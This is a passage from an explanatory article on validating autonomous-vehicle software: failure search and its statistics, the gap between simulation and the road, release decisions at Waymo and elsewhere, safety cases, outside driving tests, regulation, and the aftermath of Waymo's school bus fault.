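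The simulated scenarios don't always match real crashes. If a record lacked enough detail, or described a crash that the simulator could not reproduce, the language model invented a plausible alternative. The records also come from other companies' cars, which may have different faults.

### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is strong evidence only if engineers know how likely it was to find a failure. For random runs at realistic frequencies, they do know. By the zero-failure rule, 30 million runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the car fails less than once in ten million runs, at least in the simulator. The choice of formula matters here. Corso and colleagues give a more general one, Hoeffding's inequality:

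$$\Pr[P \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}$$

For the same claim it would require about 184 trillion runs. It is valid, but far too loose for rare failures.

A directed search gives no such figure. Corso told Stanford HAI that confidence in a system grows the longer these algorithms run without finding a weakness. That is reasonable if the algorithm is good at finding the system's weaknesses, but it may not be. Kim and colleagues ran their full method and a purely random version for nine hours each. The full method found ten distinct bugs, while the random version found four and nothing new after the third hour. Engineers who used only the random version might have concluded from the last six hours that their list was complete.

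Engineers can check a search by running it on software with a known fault. Waymo, for example, could run one on its August 2025 release, which had a fault that let cars drive past stopped school buses. If the search never finds this fault in that release, then not finding it in a newer one is very little evidence that it has been fixed.

Engineers can also measure how much the search has covered. Kim and colleagues' tests ran 84% of the functions in the planning code they examined, but reached only 63% of the possible outcomes of its decisions. One stage of the planner never ran at right turns because the car's settings always made the planner skip it. A neural network has no such list of decisions to check. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances, but these cover only the disturbances that engineers put into the simulator.

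### Repairing what the search found

Kim and colleagues patched four of Apollo's 15 faults, which accounted for 186 of the 520 hazardous behaviours. The failures disappeared, and further testing showed no apparent side effects. The patched faults were mostly wrong settings or conditions in the code, which engineers can change one at a time. The researchers did not try to patch the faults in how the planner optimises its path, including the one that put comfort ahead of braking, because changing the optimiser might break scenarios that already worked.

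With a learned policy, engineers usually have to retrain. Do and colleagues retrained four policies on scenarios from three generators and measured how often each completed a dangerous scene without an infraction:

| Policy | Before | After ChatScene | After LLM-Attacker | After SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
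| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

The scenes included sudden braking, vehicles cutting in and drivers going the wrong way. In one example with a wrong-way driver, the original policy kept applying the throttle and braked fully only at the last moment. After retraining, it released the throttle and braked early.

These are large improvements, but the test scenes came from the same three generators as the training scenes, so each retrained policy had some advantage on scenes from its own generator. That advantage probably does not explain the whole gain, because if each generator supplied a third of the tests and SPHINX had helped TCP only with its own third, TCP could have reached at most 58%. A stricter test would be to leave out one kind of scene during training, such as wrong-way drivers, and check whether the policy still improved on it.

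The success rates also don't measure side effects in ordinary driving, like AutoVLA's small loss of progress after retraining. A policy trained on hundreds of vehicles cutting in may start braking for vehicles that aren't going to cut in.

After retraining, the search has to start again, but some of the earlier work may carry over. Feng and colleagues reused their trained traffic unchanged on a second simulated driving model and again got an accurate crash rate about a thousand times faster than with ordinary traffic. Lee describes a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which looks for disturbances that make one system fail but not another. Engineers could use it to compare the software before and after an update and find failures the update introduced. To catch a fault like Waymo's, they would still have to include school buses in the simulator and count driving past one as a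 failure.

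## How far simulated results hold on the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which differences between a simulator and the road can mislead engineers. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real road hides real failures and creates false confidence. Engineers get false alarms when the simulator is harder than the road or unrealistic in some other way, and they waste time on faults that the real car doesn't have.

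### Sensors, vehicle and traffic

A driving simulator can contain three models. The sensor model computes what the cameras, radar and lidar would register. The vehicle model computes how the car moves when the software steers or brakes. The traffic model computes what other road users do, including how they respond to the car.

An error in any of the three models can change a test result. If the sensor model renders floodwater as dark, dry asphalt, no simulated test will show what the car does when it detects a flood. If the vehicle model assumes dry tyres, the simulated car will stop in a shorter distance than a real car could in the rain.

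Many simulators also omit parts of real driving. nuPlan, a benchmark built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, has no sensor model and gives the planner the true position of every object, so it can't reveal perception errors. Its pedestrians and cyclists do not react to the car because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model", according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). Its vehicles either replay their recorded motion or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

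### One merge, three drivers

Suppose a self-driving car joins a motorway lane at 20 metres per second, just ahead of a driver doing 25, and then accelerates at 1 m/s². If the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by 5²/(2 × 1) = 12.5 metres before the speeds match. The result of the test depends on who is driving behind (the figures are invented):

| Gap at the merge | Replayed driver, who cannot react | Driver who brakes at 2 m/s² after one second | Driver who brakes at 6 m/s² at once |
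|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | Collision | 4.8 metres to spare | 10.2 metres to spare |
| 5 metres | Collision | Collision | 3.2 metres to spare |

If the middle column is closest to how real people drive, testing with replayed traffic fails an acceptable merge, and testing with a driver who always yields passes a dangerous one. Replay can also make the test too easy. If the recorded driver slowed down to let a human merge, the tested car gets the same gap even if it never signals.

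Simulated drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) ignore a car in the next lane that is trying to move over, then brake too hard once it does, according to *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 13 planners in nuPlan with IDM traffic and again with SMART, a network that learned to drive from recorded traffic. Over eight seconds, SMART's vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM's.

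The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100. It combines progress, time-to-collision and comfort, and falls to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. Nearly every planner scored lower with SMART traffic, by up to eight points on the standard scenes. Results changed most in ten scenes of lane changes in dense traffic. One partly learned planner, DTPP, fell from 73 to 24 and from second place to ninth. A planner that follows the IDM formula fell only from 63 to 53, and rose from fourth place to first. The better choice between these two therefore depended on the simulator, though ten scenes are too few to rank planners reliably.

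Hagedorn and colleagues also tested the recorded human drive. It scored 94 with replayed traffic, 80 with IDM traffic and 76 with SMART traffic, although the car followed the same recorded path each time. The scores fell because the other vehicles were no longer where they had been when the human chose that path, and the recorded car could not adjust. A low score can therefore come from a mismatch between the car and the simulated traffic, even when the driving was good.

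More realistic traffic does not consistently raise or lower scores either. Hagedorn and colleagues found that planners trained only by imitation lost the most on the standard scenes. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) put a different learned traffic model into nuPlan and found that learned planners looked better relative to rule-based ones. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) attributes part of such shifts to some scoring rules that measure closeness to the human recording and so penalise a good planner for choosing another path. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), one planner did worst with cautious simulated drivers, scoring 10, compared with 24 with aggressive ones and 38 with replayed traffic.

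### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Open-loop tests don't need a traffic model that reacts, and they take far fewer resources to run. The oldest kind measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's. *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reported results from the 2023 nuPlan challenge in which one planner scored 86 in open-loop tests and 54 in closed-loop tests, while another scored 44 in open-loop tests and 92 in closed-loop tests. Closeness to the human's path is a poor measure partly because a road usually offers several good paths and the recording contains only one.

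NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still has the planner plan only once from a recording, but it checks the next four seconds for specific faults. Its original score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

where *NC* is 1 if the car causes no collision, *DAC* is 1 if it stays on the drivable area, and the other terms score time-to-collision, comfort and progress.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the systems in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated:

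| Open-loop measure | Systems | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Whole NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress only | 8 | 0.83 |
| Drivable area only | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision only | 8 | 0.59 |
| Collisions only | 8 | 0.45 |

(A perfect distance measure would give −1, since a smaller distance should mean a better score. The seven pairs of results that Wang and colleagues print actually give about −0.14, which is weaker still.)

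The weak correlation for collisions is hard to interpret. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure, so there was little difference to detect. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving, which NAVSIM hardly does. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. Because the closed-loop score combines safety and progress, the correlation does not show how well open-loop collisions predict closed-loop ones. Weighting safety and progress differently can also change the result. Hydra-NeXt, another of the eight systems, scores 66 instead of 74 under a version of the rules that penalises slowness more.

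Open-loop tests predict closed-loop performance best over short periods. In the original *NAVSIM* (2024) experiments, open-loop and closed-loop scores correlated more strongly when the closed-loop runs lasted four seconds instead of 15. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost nothing, but over several minutes it may miss a green light and run out of time.

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues added a second stage to NAVSIM to catch some of these later effects. They prepared images from positions that a car might reach after four seconds, up to two metres to either side of where the human went. The planner is tested on the original scene and then from each prepared position, and results from the positions closest to the end of its first plan count most. Across 83 planners, the linear correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.89,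 compared with 0.83 for one stage. Ten of the planners only hold a constant motion, and such easy cases tend to raise a correlation.

Cao and colleagues compared their scores with results in nuPlan, and Wang and colleagues compared theirs with results in CARLA, so none of these correlations is with driving on a road. An open-loop test that perfectly predicted a simulator's results would also reproduce all of the simulator's errors.

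### How human are the simulated drivers?

Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge is a public benchmark for traffic models. Each model gets one second of recorded traffic and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Only one future was recorded for each scene, so nobody can check directly whether the 32 versions occur in the right proportions. The scoring program makes histograms of the simulated values for features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and running a red light, then calculates how probable the recorded values are under those histograms. The realism score is a weighted average over all the features.

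*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists results from 0.3985 for vehicles that keep a constant velocity to 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a descendant of SMART. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists 0.7852 for TrajTok, a rival. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to its *Challenges* page.

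The highest possible score is below 1. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse submitted 32 copies of the recorded futures and got 0.82 on a cleaned set of scenes. Cornelisse then removed every collision and departure from the road from recorded driving in an uncleaned sample, and the result scored only 0.72. About 4% of the recorded paths contain a collision, almost certainly because of labelling errors, and a model gets a better score for reproducing these collisions.

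A traffic model can also have a good average score while missing rare behaviour. Suppose one driver in 10,000 fails to brake for a merging car, and the model never produces such a driver. Even if it scored zero on all of those drivers, its average would fall by only about 0.0001, a third of the difference between SMART-R1 and TrajTok. But a self-driving car that relies on other drivers to brake when it merges would never crash for that reason in a simulator that uses this model.

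The score ignores timing too, so a simulated driver who brakes a second too late can still have nearly the right distribution of speeds. It also excludes road users who come into view after the simulation starts, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked SUV. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a traffic model with a realism score of 0.755 collided more often than one with a score of 0.725. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains simulated drivers with the realism score as their reward, which raises the score, but they could also learn errors that the score doesn't detect.

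### Worlds that a network generates

A learned world model is a network that generates what happens next, given the scene so far and sometimes the car's own actions. Some models generate traffic movements, and others camera images or lidar readings. A related method, neural rendering, reconstructs a recorded street and draws it from new positions. AlpaSim uses neural rendering for closed-loop tests with realistic sensor data, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Cao and colleagues used a version called Gaussian splatting, which represents the street as a very large number of soft coloured blobs.

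Peng and colleagues measured the errors of several traffic generators. The same planner drove the car in each eight-second simulation:

| Traffic | Vehicles off the road | Collisions among other vehicles | Collisions with the tested car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 4.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| IDM | 0% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Generator that plans all eight seconds at once | 10.2% | 0.7% | 8.9% |
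| Peng and colleagues' generator, which updates as it goes | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The generator that could not update produced about six times as many collisions with the tested car as the recordings did, and many of these were presumably false alarms. The updating generator came close to the recordings on every measure. This is encouraging, but its collisions could still happen in different places or for different reasons than the recorded ones.

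Generated images can look realistic while misrepresenting the scene. If a school bus's stop arm faded away between two frames, each image might still seem realistic, but with the arm gone, the car would be right to drive on. Lambertenghi and colleagues list visible differences between real and simulated images, such as vehicle shapes and road markings, and point out that the effect of each difference on driving needs a separate test.

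Choosing which scenes to test on can also hide errors. Cao and colleagues discarded recordings with water droplets or flare on the camera, and reconstructions that looked poor. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but it also removes some of the rain and low sun in which a real car is more likely to fail.

### The same car, simulated and real

The most direct way to check simulated results is to run the same software in the same situation in simulation and on a real vehicle. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) did this with a small indoor vehicle and its simulated copy. It compared pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully physical driving. It measured differences in perception, vehicle motion and behaviour separately, which helps engineers find out which model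 is wrong. However, engineers can learn little from a small indoor vehicle about how a full-sized car brakes in the rain.

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed 138 intersection events and 75 events on curved roads from real drives, then ran the same driving policy in the simulated reconstructions. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. This is strong evidence that simulated results hold for ordinary driving, but weaker evidence for new situations, because the same policy in a copy of the same scene is unlikely to leave the recorded path.

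Track tests and reconstructed crashes usually replace only part of the simulation. When Feng and colleagues drove a real car on a track among virtual vehicles, the other drivers' behavior was still simulated. Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler began with real events, but its software's responses were simulated, so there is no physical result to compare them with.

Studies comparing simulation with reality seldom settle whether a system that passes or fails a test in one would do the same in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between the two. Most reported some kind of validation, but only 61 measured more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even these did not necessarily show which differences change a test result. Earlier work they cite found that failures in simulation carried over only partly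 to physical vehicles, and that different simulators gave different results for the same system.

An agreement rate can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. If a car fails on the road in 10 of 1,000 scenes and the simulator reproduces two of those failures with no false alarms, the simulated and road results agree in 99.2% of scenes, even though the simulator missed 80% of the failures.

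### Before anyone trusts a failure probability

Engineers can correct a simulator's average without making the simulator perfect. Luo and colleagues combine *n* real drives, each with a simulated copy, with *k* further simulations. If *F* is the real measurement and *G* the simulated one, their estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar F_{\text{real}} - \beta\,\big(\bar G_{\text{paired}} - \bar G_{\text{extra}}\big)$$

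where the bars are averages and β depends on how closely *F* and *G* move together. With the best β, the variance is 1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*k* + *n*) times what the real drives alone would give, where *ρ* is the correlation. For the closest distance at intersections, 138 real drives and 781 extra simulations gave the precision of 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot with a correlation of only 0.07, the extra simulations helped very little.

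Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only averages. If a car fails once in a million drives, 138 real drives will almost certainly contain no failure, so engineers cannot use them to measure how well simulated failures match real ones.

For rare failures, two error rates matter. Let *P* be the real failure probability, *m* the share of real failures that the simulator misses, and *a* the chance that it reports a failure in a run that would really have been fine. The simulator will then report

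$$P_{\text{sim}} = (1-m)P + a(1-P)$$

Suppose the true probability of failure per run, *P*, is one in a million. A simulator that catches every real failure but raises a false alarm once in 100,000 runs will report a probability 11 times too high. If it instead misses half of the real failures and raises a false alarm once in two million runs, the two errors cancel and it reports the right probability, even though half of the failures it reports are false.

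Engineers can estimate *a* by repeating simulated failures on a track, with dummies in place of people. To estimate *m*, they have to rebuild failures from real roads in the simulator and run the software version that failed. By the zero-failure rule, if the simulator reproduces all of 30 independent failures, it probably misses fewer than 10% of failures of that sort. Waymo's 24 known entries into closed freeway lanes would be too few to support that estimate, even if they were all independent.

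The scenarios must also occur in the simulator as often as they do on the road, or carry weights that correct for the difference. Both error rates depend on the policy as well as the simulator. A new version of the policy may cut in more sharply because the simulated drivers it trained with always braked. If the test simulator uses the same drivers, the update will raise *m*, but the reported failure probability may not change.

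## Deciding on release and catching failures afterwards

Simulation, track tests and road miles each leave some doubt about a new version of the driving software, but the company still has to decide whether to put it in its cars. The industry's usual standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo decides. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing specialists at nine other companies in Europe and Asia.

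### From candidate to fleet

When engineers change how the software predicts other drivers' movements, as Waymo's engineers did in August 2025, the new version is a release candidate and first goes through regression tests. Engineers rerun a library of scenarios to find regressions, which are things the old version did correctly and the new one gets wrong. They add failures and odd situations from the road to the library.

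A new version's total score can hide regressions. If the old version passed 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,930, the new one may have fixed 80 failures and introduced 50. Waymo grades its collision-avoidance scenarios in groups, so a better result in one scenario can make up for a worse one in another. It also reviews individual bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, which may catch regressions that the group grades hide. Tests can also miss faults because the same software can behave differently each time it runs a scenario. A fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 73% chance of not appearing in three runs.

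Later tests replace more of the simulation with real equipment. Engineers run the software on the car's own computer, then in a whole vehicle, then on a closed course, and then on public roads with a trained person at the wheel. Each step can reveal something new. One engineer told Song and colleagues that a network may behave differently after engineers shrink it to fit the car's computer. Some failures appear once and nobody can reproduce them, and the interviewees had no general solution for that.

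Waymo then reviews the candidate against twelve criteria. One compares its predicted collision rate with that of human drivers. Another covers traffic rules, and a third, "impeded progress", covers improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, including a car that waits too long behind a van. Favarò and colleagues don't give the target for any of the twelve. No criterion automatically outranks the others. A single event has blocked a release in the past, but senior staff normally weigh the results together. They have to decide, for example, whether fewer collisions make up for more blocked streets, so in effect they apply an objective with unpublished weights.

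The specialist in charge of each method writes a report, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the update. The board also sets the conditions of the release, such as the weather in which the cars may drive, the fleet's maximum mileage, how that mileage is divided among cities, and how quickly the update spreads.

A gradual rollout limits the harm from a bad update, but it detects rare faults poorly. If the first stage had put an update in 5% of Waymo's cars for a week in autumn 2025, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles. The school bus fault led to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so the chance of at least one citation that week would have been about 8%. The first violation that Waymo later traced to the August release did not happen until 22 September.

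After release, a field safety team watches for new problems and can suspend the service. If a problem can't wait for the next scheduled release, engineers write a hotfix. Waymo began installing its school bus hotfix six days after approving it, following what it described to NHTSA as "successful validation". That validation can't have relied mainly on road miles, because the whole fleet would have needed almost two weeks of driving without a violation to show that the violation rate had fallen below one per 1.2 million miles.

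None of the nine companies in the interviews had a universal threshold for when to stop testing. They based the decision on requirements, mileage targets, coverage figures and engineers' experience, and some interviewees said time and money also influenced it. The sample is small, and seven of the nine interviewees were contacts of the researchers, but Waymo (2025) likewise wrote that the industry had no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

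### An argument that someone can attack

*Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines a safety case as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determined that its car is safe enough to drive without a human. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a company to state its claims, support them with arguments and evidence, and let an independent assessor look for gaps. It does not prescribe a driving test or a pass mark.

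Take the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus has turned off its signals. A short argument for it might rest on five supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Tests on labelled recordings | The recordings contain few buses seen from a side street |
| The policy keeps the car stopped | Simulated and closed-course encounters | Another goal, such as clearing the way, takes priority |
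| Remote agents don't release the car too early | Checks of agents' past answers | An agent answers "No" while the signals are on |
| The company would notice a violation | Field monitoring | The car misreads the bus, so its own log looks normal |
| The evidence applies to the current software | Regression tests on this release | The update changed something the tests don't cover |

The second claim was false in Waymo's cars in autumn 2025, and the third was false in Austin on 12 January 2026.

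Splitting up the claim shows engineers where to look, but it also requires more evidence. If they want fewer than one illegal pass in 1,000 encounters, the failure rates for the first three rows have to add up to less than that, so they might allow one in 3,000 for each. By the zero-failure rule, each row then needs 9,000 trials without a failure, while a test of the whole car would need 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass.

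Waymo's own safety case is a more general argument that the company's methods, applied consistently, will produce acceptably safe releases. This argument can look just as convincing when the company approves a faulty release, so it needs checking against events on the road. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) mentions safety performance indicators for this purpose. An indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, such as illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses. If it exceeds its limit, the claim is false and the company has to revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

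### A driving test by outsiders

Companies write their own safety cases and choose their own tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an outside body could run without knowing how the software works.

The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded possible test cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out cases that need no real response and cases beyond what human drivers managed. From the rest, they sampled the hardest cases most densely. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

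A car that passes every case is supposed to have the skill with 95% confidence. That figure depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The harder the case, the smaller the range of similar cases this assumption covers. In the cut-in test, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. But Li and colleagues found that most of the eight autopilots they tested could pass a hard case and fail an easier one. The 95% is therefore better understood as a measure of how much of the range the test covers.

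In the second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives a whole route in simulated traffic. Like Feng and colleagues' method, the test uses importance sampling.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to the current version of Autoware. It passed six of the 14 skills. These are some of the results:

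| Skill | Test cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the car's lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |

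Autoware passed the test with the stopped vehicle, but it kept an excessive distance in 67% of runs. Excess caution doesn't affect the test result, so a car could pass and still annoy the drivers behind it.

On the simulated route, Autoware had about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Small errors in the simulated traffic can't explain a gap that large. The test also exposed faults that nobody had listed. In one small roundabout, the car planned a new path around a vehicle that was edging in, then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. At a junction, the car stopped in the middle of a left turn because it expected a vehicle facing a red light to drive through. Several crashes happened when the car had right of way and did not slow for drivers who clearly weren't going to yield.

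These results show that the tests can identify a poor driver, but not whether they could distinguish a good update from a slightly worse one, which would take many more runs. Autoware received the true positions of other vehicles, so the results exclude perception errors. The only traffic law tested was stopping at red lights, and none of the tests included a school bus.

Researchers tested two skills on a track with a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. The car passed all ten cases, which involved a dummy vehicle turning left and a dummy child crossing the road. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers present the test as a demonstration of the method. Anyone can buy a Tesla and test it, but Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so outsiders would need its cooperation or a legal requirement to test them.

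### Who has to approve an update

No US federal agency approves a driving policy in advance. Brookings noted in 2024 that no level of US government required a company to make the case that its cars were reasonably safe. NHTSA acts mainly after release, through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. Its powers at that stage are considerable. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each school bus incident, the rules for letting a car proceed, every relevant software change since March 2020, and any planned for the next 120 days. A company that fails to answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million.

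States can require more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to companies that state they have tested their cars and reasonably determined them to be safe. It also approves the operational design domain, as it did for Waymo in November 2025. It can suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving a year later.

The European Union requires approval before release. Under its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its evidence and tests the vehicle. After release, the manufacturer must report safety problems and tell the authority about changes to the approved system. As adopted, the regulation limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation, with careful and competent human drivers as the safety standard.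 A licensed company stays responsible for how the car drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before that.

A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, with a vote planned for that June. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. A parallel text serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. China allows automated cars through pilot programmes and local permits. Since February 2025 it has also required manufacturers to get permission before sending out an update that changes automated driving functions at Level 3 or above.

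When a driving policy changes every few weeks, how regulators handle updates may matter more than the first approval. The version of Waymo's software that a regulator would have approved in July 2025 did not have the school bus fault. But if every update needed outside approval, a hotfix would probably take longer than six days, and the faulty version would stay on the road in the meantime.

### Why a validated fix can fail

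NHTSA's recall query into the school bus fix covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not established why incidents continued after the fix, but a fix that passes its tests can still fail for several reasons.

Engineers usually start from the incidents they know about. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault. If its engineers had replayed all 12 and the repaired software had passed every time, it could still fail in up to 22% of similar encounters under the zero-failure rule. That figure would be too low if they had designed the fix around the same 12, because a policy can learn to handle particular examples. Keeping a few incidents out of the design and using them only for the final test would give better evidence.

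Known incidents are also an uneven sample. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, someone had to see the car pass the bus. A test library built from these reports would include many streets in Austin and few in cities where buses lack cameras.

A fix for one failure may not cover small variations of it. NHTSA's information request covers cars that pass a school bus while it is preparing to load, while children are getting on or off, while loading is ending, and at any other time when the stop arm is out. Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped or began to stop and then drove on. Fixing that fault might not help a car that never starts to stop because the arm has only just begun to move.

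The remote agents who answer the car's questions need testing as well. A simulated test in which they always answer correctly will pass the software that drove past the bus in Austin in January. Engineers could instead make the simulated agent give one wrong answer in 100 and check whether the car detects the stop arm and stays stopped anyway. They would also have to test real agents with real video, since a badly worded question or a poor camera angle could make mistakes much more common.

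Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a person records it, and schools close for much of the summer. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said in late 2025 its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough calculation put them at perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, a figure necessary for any fair comparison.

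### Driving in fewer places

A company can quickly stop a failure it doesn't understand by narrowing the operational design domain. If its cars stay off freeways, they can't enter closed freeway lanes, whether the underlying problem is perception, prediction or a bad tradeoff. This works only while the restriction lasts. When Waymo's cars returned to freeways, they drove into construction zones again.

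Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA later asked in an email whether Waymo had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to Koopman, Waymo refused the district's request, though it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or avoided buses using online services that track them.

A rough calculation shows what the company would give up. Suppose school buses run for four hours each weekday, or 12% of the week, and Waymo's mileage is spread evenly. Its overall rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles then works out to about seven per million miles during those hours. If human drivers took over a million of those miles, Waymo's seven violations would be avoided, but by its own crash figures there would be about three more crashes with injuries. Some of the human drivers would also pass school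 buses illegally.

On these numbers, a complete stop would prevent injuries only if nearly one in two illegal passes hurt somebody. That partly supports Waymo's refusal. But the calculation assumes that people would drive every mile that Waymo gave up, although nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. It also leaves out a third option, keeping cars off streets where a bus was about to stop, which would remove far fewer miles and prevent most of the same violations.

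### Finding failures on public roads

Koopman's main complaint is about who decides when a company should stop operating its cars. He argues that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, while state regulators took no noticeable action against Waymo. He proposes something like a points system for automated vehicles, in which repeated violations would force a company to suspend its service or stop driving in certain conditions. He also wants a federal road test that includes school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. The test would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and make recalls easier to justify, though it would not prove that a car is safe.

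A points system would need adjusting for fleet size. Waymo's 12 citations came over about 14 million miles, which would take one person around a thousand years to drive. Counting violations per encounter would be fairer than counting them per company. But a fault in one copy of the software is usually in every copy, so a single violation is stronger evidence about the rest of the fleet than one person's mistake is about other people.

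Koopman also asked whether the school bus failures were old, in which case Waymo should have found them earlier, or new, in which case the miles driven by previous software gave no assurance about them. The fault described in Waymo's recall report was new, so the second criticism applies.

Developers reply that testing can only predict how a release will perform, and that road data must then confirm the prediction. Favarò and colleagues include field monitoring among the twelve criteria, and say that responding quickly to problems limits the remaining uncertainty. After the school bus incidents, Waymo's Mauricio Peña said that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025). One of Koopman's readers asked whether a few rare weaknesses are worth accepting if self-driving cars greatly reduce deaths and injuries overall.

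As developers say, some failures will first appear on public roads because no test contains everything. This is a good defence for a failure that nobody could reasonably have expected, but a poor one for driving past a stopped school bus. Every learner driver in America has to know the rule against it, and engineers can test for it on a closed course with a real bus. A low overall crash rate does not oblige a company to keep a known fault on the road when it could avoid most of the risk by changing a few routes.

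Waymo sets its safety targets before each review but doesn't publish them. It could announce in advance the number of illegal passes per 1,000 stopped school buses at which it would keep its cars off school routes. Outsiders could then argue about that number before anyone had a violation to defend.
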